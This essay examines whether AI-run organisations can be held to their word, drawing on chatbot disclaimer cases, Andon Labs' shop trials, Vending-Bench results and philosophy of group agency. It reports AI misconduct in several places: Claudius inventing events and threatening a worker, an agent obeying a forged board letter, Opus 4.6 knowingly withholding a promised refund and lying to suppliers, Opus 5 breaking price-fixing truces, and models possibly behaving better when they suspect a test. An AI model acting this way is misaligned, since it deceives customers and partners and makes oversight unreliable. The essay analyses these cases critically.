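A disclaimer can help a company by changing what its customers can reasonably believe. Suppose a notice above the chat window says, "This assistant can't agree prices. Our office must confirm every quote by email." A customer who has read this can't easily claim that she thought a £40 quote was final. A sign in a restaurant saying that waiters can't give discounts would have much the same effect.

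A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is less useful, because it doesn't tell the customer which answers to doubt. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy in the same message as the wrong answer, and the airline was still liable. A general warning might still persuade a court that a customer should have checked a surprising answer, especially if a lot of money was at stake.

Companies may also put disclaimers in terms that few customers read. Air Canada relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms for carrying passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. Replying to Hedley, Kelvin Low wondered what the terms were and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. The tribunal didn't have to decide this. In many countries, unfair terms can't be enforced against consumers.

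Disclaimers can fail between businesses too. Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but its main agreement said that completed orders were irreversible. The Court of Appeal held that none of Quoine's terms entitled it to cancel the trades unilaterally.

A notice to users protects a company even less against people who never agreed to it. Google labelled its overviews as AI-generated and provided further information about them, but the publishers were complaining about what potential customers read in the overviews, not about misunderstanding the label themselves.

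The caterer could also weaken its own notice by ignoring it. If the office has honoured every quote from the assistant for a year without sending any confirmations, a regular customer has good reason to think that the quotes don't need to be confirmed.

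## What has happened when AI systems ran businesses?

When a caterer's AI assistant quotes £40 a head, the owner can still decide to honour the price. Since 2025, a few companies have gone further and let AI systems run small businesses day to day, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Most of these trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they work on their own for long periods.

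### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the system, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices, talk to customers on Slack, and email wholesalers and the people who restocked the fridge. It was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

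Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. When staff started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. It also let people talk it into discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

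On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no one by that name worked. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded an imaginary meeting at which security explained that, as a joke, it had been modified to believe it was human. It gave staff this explanation and went back to work.

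Claudius's promise to deliver in person resembles the empty commitments that Tang and colleagues found in the laboratory. But Andon Labs' employees did carry goods to the office for an hourly fee, so they could have delivered the orders instead, just as shopkeepers who promise to deliver something often send somebody else. The explanation was worse than the promise, because if a customer had asked why Claudius had believed it could deliver in person wearing a blazer, Claudius would have given a made-up reason. Being answerable means giving true reasons, and Claudius had no dependable way of finding out what its reasons were.

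### A manager for the shopkeeper

The later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could now look up its customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item, take payment before ordering and set itself reminders. It still couldn't buy anything without checking with a human. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and by the end of the phase it rarely had a loss-making week.

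The developers also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, required its approval for every financial decision, and ruled out margins below 50%. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the business kept losing revenue. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

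Procedures helped much more. Claudius had previously quoted prices and delivery times without checking them, but now it had to look them up before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but customers could believe the quotes. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which gives a company a kind of institutional memory. Better instructions also helped, and so did handing T-shirts and other merchandise to a separate agent with its own tools. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the developers kept adjusting the set-up and the staff were getting tired of haggling.

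Humans still had to stop some commitments. An engineer asked Claudius to set a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal and apologised. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius also tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague said that Claudius had no authority to employ people, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the hire anyway.

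Claudius and Cash were right to back down in both cases, because they had heard a good reason, but they also gave way to bad ones. During a vote on what to call the new CEO, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that the colleague was now in charge. The project's overseers had to take the job back from him.

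Anthropic later lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted on Hacker News, Claudius received an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Cash discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

Pettit would expect a company's officers to obey its board, and Cash obeyed what it took to be a board decision, but the letter was forged. A human manager might also be fooled, though most would probably call someone to check before giving away the stock.

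### A shop with an AI manager and human clerks

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an AI agent named Luna. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

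The shop has lost money so far. Its early loss was about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Soon after the opening, Luna said it could turn a profit within three months, though the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It hadn't done so by mid-August. Luna had only made a forecast, so it didn't break its word, but anyone who relied on that forecast would have good reason to trust the next one less.

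Luna wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training for an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Employees plan around a policy even though it isn't quite a promise, and those who come on time can fairly complain if their manager forgets to apply it to everyone else.

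Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. The SFGate reporter thought that humans had to approve everything. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. When Luna tells him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to pick up a loose coaster that is actually an electrical cover. The accounts could all be partly true, since a manager may be free to order candles but still need permission to dismiss someone.

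Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and names Luna as its owner. But Andon Labs holds the lease, put up the money, employs the staff and guarantees their pay whatever Luna decides. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the wages. The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, and Luna's whole budget would have covered little more than thirteen months of it, so a landlord would have been unwise to sign a lease that relied on Luna to pay. According to Bloomberg, Luna also applied for a loan, and a sensible lender would have asked who would repay it.

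Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an AI agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept going off. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports sales of 44,000 kronor and one event that Mona ran at a loss for publicity.

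The journalist Evan Ratliff tried the opposite arrangement, with AI staff under a human. He told Scientific American that he was the only human among the co-founders and employees of his start-up, HurumoAI. He created the AI agents first and then created the company with them. He wanted to find out what such agents could and couldn't do (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). But Futurism describes him as the one "calling the shots", so AI systems staffed HurumoAI but didn't really run it, and calling an agent a co-founder doesn't give it the power to commit the company to anything.

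### Who paid when things went wrong?

In the office trial, Anthropic made the model, provided the premises and employed the customers. Andon Labs did the physical work and also posed as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. In San Francisco, Andon Labs funds Luna, rents the shop and employs the clerks. When these businesses made mistakes, one of the two companies could absorb the loss or tell the system to stop. These cases therefore don't show what would happen if an AI-run firm owed more than it had and nobody else would cover its debts.

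The customers were unusual too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. Anthropic's staff immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, which helped reveal weaknesses but gave little indication of how often ordinary customers would encounter them. The staff were also unlikely to sue over a small purchase such as a tungsten cube, while a customer who had planned a wedding around one of Claudius's promises might have taken a broken promise more seriously.

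Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise Andon Labs. The founders say they expect AI-run shops to appear regardless, and would rather run the first ones themselves and watch them closely. Both explanations could be right. If the publicity is worth more to Andon Labs than the shop's sales, the company can keep the shop open and pay its bills long after an ordinary owner would have closed it.

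A bigger gap in the evidence is that the published accounts describe individual broken promises, usually because they were funny, but don't count how many promises were made and kept. Claudius must have delivered hundreds of the drinks it promised. Without a count, we can't compare it with a human shopkeeper, who also forgets orders. New boutiques with human managers often lose money too. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want to run companies on Pion, the platform behind its own businesses. Their customers may keep better records of what the systems promised.

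### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages an imaginary vending machine business for a simulated year. The current version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The models start with $500, according to Inc. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. No real customer gains or loses anything.

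Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,017 in February 2026, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 was instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, and it seems to have followed that instruction literally.

A simulated customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and Opus 4.6 promised her $3.50. When the model later noticed that it hadn't paid, it wrote that "it's a small amount and I said I would", but also that every dollar counted, according to a slide from Andon Labs' talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026). It never sent the money, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which summarises Andon Labs' report. The model had also calculated that answering more emails would take more than $3.50 worth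 of its time, which seems like a reason to pay Bonnie and avoid further emails.

In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, which would be more than fifty refunds at $3.50 each. The model may never have promised many of these unpaid refunds, so the figure doesn't show how many promises it broke.

Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It got a 40% price cut from one by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been buying from their competitors. In a version of the test where several models compete, it sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, Futurism reports.

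Newer models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception of this kind in that model, though it still joined some price cartels. The model also earned less than its predecessors, but its honesty may not be the reason. It did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2 as well, and an interview with the founders on Latent Space discusses Blueprint Bench as a test of spatial intelligence, where lying would hardly help, so the model may just have been weaker in some respects. Two weeks later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the next model had gone back to deceiving suppliers, for example by claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

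*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a July contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 once abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while competitors undercut Kimi K3. These agreements were attempts to fix prices, which American law prohibits, so customers were better off when they collapsed. Still, a business that abandons even a bad agreement without telling the other party is a poor partner.

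Opus 5 ignored customers with valid complaints instead of repeating the false refund promises. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* puts its total refunds at $8.54 across six runs of the competition. This is more truthful than what happened to Bonnie, but the customers are no better off. A firm that never makes promises can't break them, but if it also ignores complaints, it is less answerable than a firm that promises a refund and forgets to send it.

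The models may have known that none of this was real. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" and called its world a simulation. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin says that today's models can tell fairly well when someone is testing them. If Opus 4.6 thought that Bonnie was a character in a game, its decision to keep her $3.50 was like a bluff in poker, and is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer. According to TechFeed, Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about good results too, since a model that behaves honestly because it suspects a test may stop when it thinks the test is over.

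### Four ways of failing to keep one's word

These failures don't all count equally against the idea that an AI system could be answerable for what it says. Some suggest that the system lacks the capacity to make commitments, and others that it has the capacity but can't be relied on to use it.

| Kind of failure | Example | Counts mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about past acts | Claudius "signed a contract" at Evergreen Terrace | Capacity, unless the system is lying |
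| Promise outside the system's powers | Claudius will deliver in person | Capacity to make that promise |
| Promise forgotten | Luna loses track of its attendance policy | Reliability, if the system has a record it can use |
| Promise knowingly broken | Opus 4.6 decides not to pay Bonnie | Reliability |

Inventing past events is the most serious sign of incapacity, because a system that can't tell which contracts it has signed can't keep them or explain itself when somebody complains. Opus 4.6 also made a false statement about the past when it told the supplier it had been a loyal customer. But that claim was useful to the model, as it would be to a dishonest human buyer, so it is evidence of bad character more than of confusion.

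Promises that a system lacks the authority to make are easier to fix. No tool could have let Claudius wear a blazer, but the shop's owners could have created the guard's job and paid a legal wage. Claudius lacked the authority to offer that job, and it withdrew the offer as soon as someone told it so. Companies deal with the same problem in new employees by telling them what they may sign.

Luna's memory contained the policy, and Luna applied it once Andon Labs told it to look. This counts against Luna's reliability, because it could follow its rules but didn't until prompted. If the product had kept no record of the policy, Luna would have lacked the capacity to apply it. Pettit's reply to companies that plead incapacity applies to Andon Labs, which could have given Luna a weekly reminder to check its rules.

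Opus 4.6 had more or less forgotten its promise to refund Bonnie, and when it noticed the promise, it chose to break it. This is the best evidence in any of these trials that a model can connect an earlier promise with a present choice. In Shi and colleagues' games, most models went back on announcements without appearing to notice. Opus 4.6 treated its promise as a reason to pay, but decided that saving $3.50 mattered more. We blame people who knowingly break a promise, which a dog can't do, though we also stop taking their word.

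The clearest examples of deliberate dishonesty come from the simulation, while the real shops suffered mostly from confusion, forgetfulness and too much generosity. This doesn't show that models are honest with real customers, because Claudius and Luna ran on Claude's Sonnet models, whereas the worst behavior in the simulation came from Opus and Fable models under harsher instructions. Andon Labs could test whether dealing with real customers makes a difference by putting one of the newer models in charge of a real fridge, telling it to do whatever it takes, and counting the refunds it pays.

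## What would bind an AI-run organisation to its own statements?

One system often promises a refund that another system has to pay. In an ordinary company, employees make sure that promised refunds are paid. Pettit says that a group's members give a spokesperson's words their authority by being prepared to do what those words require. If AI systems do most of the work, we need to know what this readiness achieves and whether software could achieve it.

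When a sales manager makes a promise for a company, the other members' readiness to act on it makes the promise likely to be kept, because the accounts department will pay what the manager agreed to. Software might do this better than people, since resentment and absence wouldn't interrupt its payments. But the members' readiness also makes the promise the company's own, because they have accepted the manager's authority. It is less clear that a payment program has accepted anything.

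### Do the members have to know what they are doing?

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, compares companies with ant colonies and beehives. A colony pursues its goals in changing circumstances, for instance by finding new nesting sites, so it acts much like a single animal. The ants themselves follow more or less mechanical programs and have no discretion over them, like the cells in a body. But Pettit thinks people can form a group agent only by acquiescing, which means playing the part the group gives them and accepting that others will play theirs.

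This acquiescence must be intentional, but it needn't be voluntary or enthusiastic. Pettit's example is a climber who doesn't want to endanger her health but knows that climbing endangers it, which is enough for a weak kind of intention. Similarly, a warehouse worker who took the job to avoid starving and cares only about her wages can be a member of the company, as long as she foresees that following instructions will help the company do what it does.

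An AI-run firm could contain parts of both kinds. A program that pays every refund marked "due" is like an ant. A language model that runs the dispatch office might decide which parcel goes first by using information about what the firm sells, what it has promised and what the office is for. If this counts as knowing, the model passes Pettit's weaker test, but if knowing requires consciousness, it probably doesn't. Pettit doesn't discuss the case, because he defines group agency as something human beings exercise together.

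His reason for the test is also specific to human beings. We think a person could in principle have to justify anything she does for a group, so we can't treat her contribution as a reflex. That doesn't show that an organisation made of other parts needs members who acquiesce. A woman who signs a loan agreement has made a promise, even though her hand hasn't acquiesced in anything. An AI-run firm might likewise be one agent whose parts are more like hands than employees. Its customers have little reason to care whether the parts are like hands or employees, as long as they reliably do what the firm has promised through its authorised voice.

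A firm with no knowing members loses some flexibility. Suppose a payment program sends a refund to a bank account that the customer has closed, then marks the refund as paid. An employee would probably realise that the customer hasn't received the money. Keeping a promise often involves steps that nobody listed in advance, so some parts of the organisation must be able to work out what the promise was for.

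An AI-run organisation may also lose a motive for keeping its word. Human members have a reason to back their spokespersons, because nobody would deal with the company otherwise. Pettit adds that the prospect of being trusted can keep a group's intention in place, which is why a group can pledge to do something, though it can't pledge to go on believing something, because its beliefs have to follow the evidence. Software may carry out promises only because somebody configured it to, and that person could reconfigure it at any time. The customer would then be relying on that person. Employees can stop cooperating too, but it is hard to change the minds of five hundred people overnight without anyone noticing.

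### Firms staffed by people and AI systems

All AI-run businesses so far have still involved some people. Philosophers have begun to ask what happens to a group's obligations when AI systems join it. This question was one of the themes of an Oxford workshop announced in PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025).

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, starts from a scandal in Britain's National Health Service, which gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing the risk. Many people made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame may be small, so he thinks only the group is fully to blame. He then imagines a future Boeing in which AI systems have replaced many of the engineers, managers and quality inspectors, and asks whether that company could be to blame for an unsafe plane.

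Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. Today's Boeing has this grasp through its human members. AI systems plausibly can't contribute any, at least for now, but the remaining humans still could. However, a company is culpable for a particular action only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that action, and Storrs-Fox thinks this requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. A future Boeing might therefore employ plenty of conscientious people and still not be culpable for a fault, because none of them played such a role in causing it.

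He doesn't specify which roles humans have to fill, and a place in the process is clearly not enough. Suppose an AI system needs an employee's approval to refuse a refund, but she has ten seconds for each case and sees only an order number. She can't exercise much judgement. A colleague who never handles individual refunds, but writes the refund rules, reads the complaints each week and can switch the system off, may exercise far more. So people's time, information and power seem to matter more than how many decisions they approve.

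On this view, a company could escape blame by replacing the people who might have stopped it. Storrs-Fox sees this danger and wants regulators and corporate leaders to make sure that mixed groups have humans in the right roles. But the company may still be to blame for the earlier decision to remove those people, just as we blame a drunk driver who couldn't brake in time for deciding to drink before driving. This answer works less well for a firm that never had people in those roles, though its founders might still be to blame for setting it up that way.

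Another option is to blame the human members as a separate group. Storrs-Fox replies that the left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, because nothing coordinates them apart from the company, and they wouldn't become one if AI systems replaced all their right-handed colleagues. That is convincing for a few people scattered across a large firm. But a human board of directors that meets every month and votes on what the AI systems may do is probably a group agent already. Storrs-Fox can accept this, since he claims only that many possible cases include no human-only agent.

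Some philosophers would give the AI systems a share of the responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* describes a view on which robots aren't full moral agents but influence what people do enough to be partially responsible for the results. The paper itself denies that robots are morally responsible.

The philosopher Kendy Hess gives a company's structure a larger role. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) argues that companies can be moral agents in Kant's sense without being conscious. It considers three increasingly demanding accounts of what such an agent must do and concludes that companies can meet all three. The first requires acting on principles that everyone could follow and treating humanity as an end in itself. Pettit, citing earlier work by Hess, says that a company's decision-making structure may be spread over a large network of smaller ones. If a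 company's principles belong to that network, replacing the people in it with software might not matter, as long as the network kept working the same way. Hess later gave a keynote, "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology", at the Oxford workshop, according to the agenda in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

People have always interpreted companies' principles for them. A retailer might have the principle that it never keeps money from customers who received nothing, but this doesn't settle what to do about a parcel that the courier left with a neighbour who has since moved away. Someone who agrees with Storrs-Fox could say that an employee's moral sense fills the gap. A defender of Hess could answer that the company's structure brought the question to that employee and gave effect to her answer. To know whether her moral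 sense or the structure contributes more, we would need to see how a similar structure without people handles cases its rules don't cover.

This disagreement is about guilt, though, and mostly doesn't matter to a customer who wants a refund. The retailer owes her the money even if it is incapable of guilt, and she needs an organisation that will pay.

### Six requirements

In place of employees who are prepared to keep the company's word, an AI-run organisation would need:

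- **A public rule on who may speak for it, and on what.** For example, outsiders should be able to find out that the sales system can promise delivery dates but can't offer credit.
- **A lasting record of commitments.** It has to exist outside the conversation in which the promise was made, and show who is owed what, by when, and whether it is still owed.
- **Other parts that treat the record as binding.** The payment system may check whether a refund is due. It may not decide afresh whether paying would be worthwhile.
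- **A check for conflicting commitments.** Without it, two copies of the sales system could promise the same item to different people. If a conflict gets through anyway, something has to decide how to repair it.
- **A channel for challenge that can change conduct.** A complaints system that can only apologise doesn't meet this requirement.
- **Continuity when models are replaced.** A new model has to take over the promises of the old one.

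Experiments by Wei and colleagues show why a record of promises also has to include releases from them. In some runs of their office chat, in which people cancel an assistant's promises, the researchers gave the models an accurate list of open promises and the people they were owed to. This made some models worse. With the list, Gemma-4-12B carried out 74% of the promises it had been validly released from, up from 53%, because the list still showed them as open. When the researchers added a line recording the release, the figure fell to 32%.

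When models kept their own ledgers, the share of promises Gemma carried out after being released from them fell to 4%. But without a rule about who could cancel a promise, the models recorded a cancellation by someone with no right to make it as a valid release in 42% to 85% of runs. A ledger and a one-paragraph rule worked best together. GPT-6-luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the rule alone and 83% with both.

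A record of commitments doesn't bind an AI system by itself. Llama-3.1-8B correctly recorded 97% of valid releases from promises in its ledger, yet still carried out 24% of the promises it had been released from. A company could reduce this risk by having ordinary software block any action that contradicts the ledger, so that keeping a promise doesn't depend on whether a model follows the ledger.

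In the same study, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B often ignored a direct cancellation by the person it had promised, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. But the larger model dropped promises on the word of people with no right to cancel them in 64% of runs, compared with 18% for the smaller one. These figures are for models without the rule about cancelling. A firm that upgraded from the smaller model to the larger, changing nothing else, would have fewer ignored cancellations but more promises wrongly dropped. The firm would be sensible to test a new model on copies of its open commitments before giving it the real ones.

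A record is also useless if promises aren't entered in it. When Tang and colleagues gave small models a scheduler, 14.8% of replies to users' requests still failed, for example because a model promised a reminder without setting one. The researchers then had a checker review each reply and made the model rewrite any that it flagged. This cut the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points, but the models also refused slightly more requests they could have fulfilled. The checker reduced false promises but didn't set the missing reminders. An organisation could go further and hold back every promise until it is in the record.

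### How a computer can represent a promise

Computer scientists worked out how to represent commitments long before chatbots could make them. Early work mostly treated an agent's commitment as its persistence in its own intentions. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi traced a path from individual intentions to the commitments of groups and organisations. The computer scientist Munindar Singh and others then defined commitments as relations between agents. In its simplest form, a commitment has four parts:

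C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition is true. Tang and colleagues use a version that also includes a period in which the debtor must act and a way to release the debtor.

Suppose an online shop's AI sales system tells a customer, "We'll deliver your desk within 14 days or refund you." The debtor is the shop, because the sales system only speaks for the shop. The creditor is the customer, the condition is that she pays £180, and the result is either the desk or a refund. The promise doesn't state when the refund is due, so the system has to specify that when it fills in the entry. Say it chooses three days after the delivery deadline and tells her so.

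The commitment then moves between states:

- *Created*: the shop has made the promise, but she hasn't paid yet.
- *Due*: she has paid, so the shop owes her the desk or the refund.
- *Discharged*: she has received one of them.
- *Cancelled*: the commitment has ended without either, for example because she released the shop from it.
- *Violated*: the time has run out and she has received neither.

Some of these changes need only evidence, such as a payment or a delivery receipt, but cancelling a promise also needs authority. Wei and colleagues, following Singh, give that authority to the creditor, anyone the creditor names, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. This works well in an office where the operator makes rules for colleagues, but when the operator is also the debtor, the shop could write a policy that lets it release itself. Any such policy should therefore be part of what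 the customer agreed to when she paid.

Tang and colleagues cite another principle from this literature, that one agent can't directly commit another. The sales system can't make the dispatch system owe anyone a desk just by announcing it. The sales system can still act as a spokesperson if the shop gives the dispatch system a standing instruction to fulfil whatever the sales system properly records. The dispatch system is then committed before any particular promise exists. This is close to Pettit's idea that members accept in advance what a spokesperson will say.

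The advantage of this definition is that it relies only on public facts. Someone with access to the messages, the rules and the receipts can work out that the shop owes £180, due on the 18th, without knowing whether any of its systems has intentions, so people can agree on the debt even if they disagree about whether language models have minds.

A ledger also leaves out why a promise was broken. It marks a promise as "violated" whether the shop never meant to deliver or its warehouse flooded, though a customer might reasonably forgive only the flooded shop. It can't easily hold vague promises, such as "we'll look after you", or unspoken ones, such as the commitment not to lie. A ledger could describe a parking meter's debts equally well, so having one doesn't show that an organisation understands what it owes.

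### A desk that doesn't arrive

The shop takes the order on 1 March. It has five desks in the warehouse and has promised four of them to other people. The whole business runs on AI systems and ordinary software, and it meets all six requirements.

| Date | What happens | State of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The sales system confirms that one desk is free, records the promise and sends it to the customer | Created |
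| 1 March | She pays £180, the stock system reserves the desk and the dispatch system schedules it | Due |
| 5 March | The shop switches to a new sales model, which receives the list of open promises | Due |
| 13 March | The courier leaves the desk at the wrong house and scans it as delivered | Discharged, wrongly |
| 16 March | The customer complains, and the complaints system compares the scan with the courier's location and reopens the entry | Due |
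| 17 March | The payment system confirms that nobody has refunded her yet, pays £180 and attaches the receipt | Discharged |

The shop does not break its promise, even though the customer never gets a desk, because it offered a refund as an alternative. It would have broken the promise if it had not paid the refund by the end of 18 March.

The payment system ends up with £180 less, though it made no mistake itself. If it could judge each refund on its merits, it might decide to keep the money, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Bonnie's $3.50. In this shop it is allowed to check only whether the refund is due and whether it has already been paid. It should still be able to stop a payment that looks fraudulent and send it for review, while the debt stays on the record.

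For three days the shop's record wrongly showed the desk as delivered, and only the customer knew. A system that treated its own record as final would have told her that she had the desk. The complaints system can reopen the entry because it has access to evidence other than the scan. If it does its job fully, the shop will also stop accepting a scan as proof of delivery when the courier was in another street, so that the next customer doesn't have to complain as well.

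The promise to the customer depends on smaller ones between the systems, such as the courier's promise to the dispatch system. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how AI agents could manage chains like this. An agent that takes on a task reports important changes to the agent that delegated it. If the task fails, the delegating agent can close that commitment and make a new one with someone else, while unaffected work continues. If the courier's van had broken down on 11 March, the dispatch system could have hired another courier and the customer might never have known. When a main commitment ends, the agents also close the smaller ones that supported it. For example, they would cancel any second delivery attempt once the shop has paid the refund.

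Now suppose the same shop has no shared record. On 1 March the sales system makes the same promise, but records it only in the transcript of that conversation. The stock system receives the desk order without a deadline. The dispatch system therefore has no deadline to meet, though it happens to send the desk in time, and the courier leaves it at the wrong house as before. On 15 March nothing happens, because no system has any information that something is due.

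The customer writes in on 16 March. The new sales model finds her order, which the courier has marked as delivered, and looks up the shop's refund policy. It replies that she can have her £180 back once she returns the desk. She answers that the desk never arrived and that the shop promised her a refund, and she attaches a screenshot. The model can't check whether the screenshot is real, and accepting it would be risky because anyone can fake one. Claudius's business gave away its stock after accepting a forged letter.

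None of these systems has lied or ignored an instruction, and each could truthfully explain its actions, but the shop still hasn't kept its promise. The promise may well be legally binding, but nothing inside the organisation will make it pay until the customer gets someone outside to insist. Making the sales model more honest wouldn't help, because it was already honest on 1 March. Giving each system a private notebook wouldn't help much either, because the payment system couldn't read the promise in the sales system's notes.

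### Identity, delegation and signed mandates

Even in the well-run shop, the customer had to trust that she was talking to the shop's own sales system and that the system was allowed to promise refunds. An identity scheme deals with the first problem by linking an AI system to a responsible person or company. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identification. A delegation scheme deals with the second by setting out what the system may do for that company.

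A shop can set out what its sales system may promise in a signed mandate. This is a short statement, for example that the system may promise refunds of up to £500 until 31 December, which the shop signs with a secret digital key. The customer's software checks the signature against a key that the shop has published, and the check fails if anyone has changed £500 to £5,000. The mandate would be much better evidence of authority than the chatbot's own answer, because a faulty or deceptive system could claim authority it lacks but couldn't produce the shop's signature.

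Wei and colleagues discuss two 2026 approaches to ranking the people who give instructions to an AI system. One is a benchmark that gives each user an authority level and settles conflicting instructions in favour of the higher one. The other is a system that enforces such levels outside the model, so persuading the model isn't enough to get round the rules. But ranking people doesn't determine who can cancel an organisation's promise. The shop's chief executive outranks everyone who works there, but she can't release the shop from its debt to a customer. The customer can, despite having no rank in the shop.

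Other 2026 work that Wei and colleagues cite found that AI agents act on lapsed authority, and that an agent can keep using a withdrawn permission because its memory has lost the withdrawal. The customer's software should therefore check that the mandate is still valid when the sales system makes the promise. A later change to the mandate shouldn't affect that promise, so if the shop withdraws the old sales model's mandate on 5 March, the promise of 1 March still stands.

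Schemes of this kind would largely meet the requirement for a public rule on who may speak, but would do little to meet the other five. A valid mandate doesn't reserve a desk, record what is due in the payment system or correct a wrong entry. The shop could use the same technology to sign each promise as well as the mandate, and give the customer a copy. In the shop with no shared record, the customer could then have sent the new sales model a signed promise it could verify. The model would also need an instruction to treat a signed promise as a debt, and a way to get the payment system to pay it.

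## Could an AI-run organisation be made to pay or to answer?

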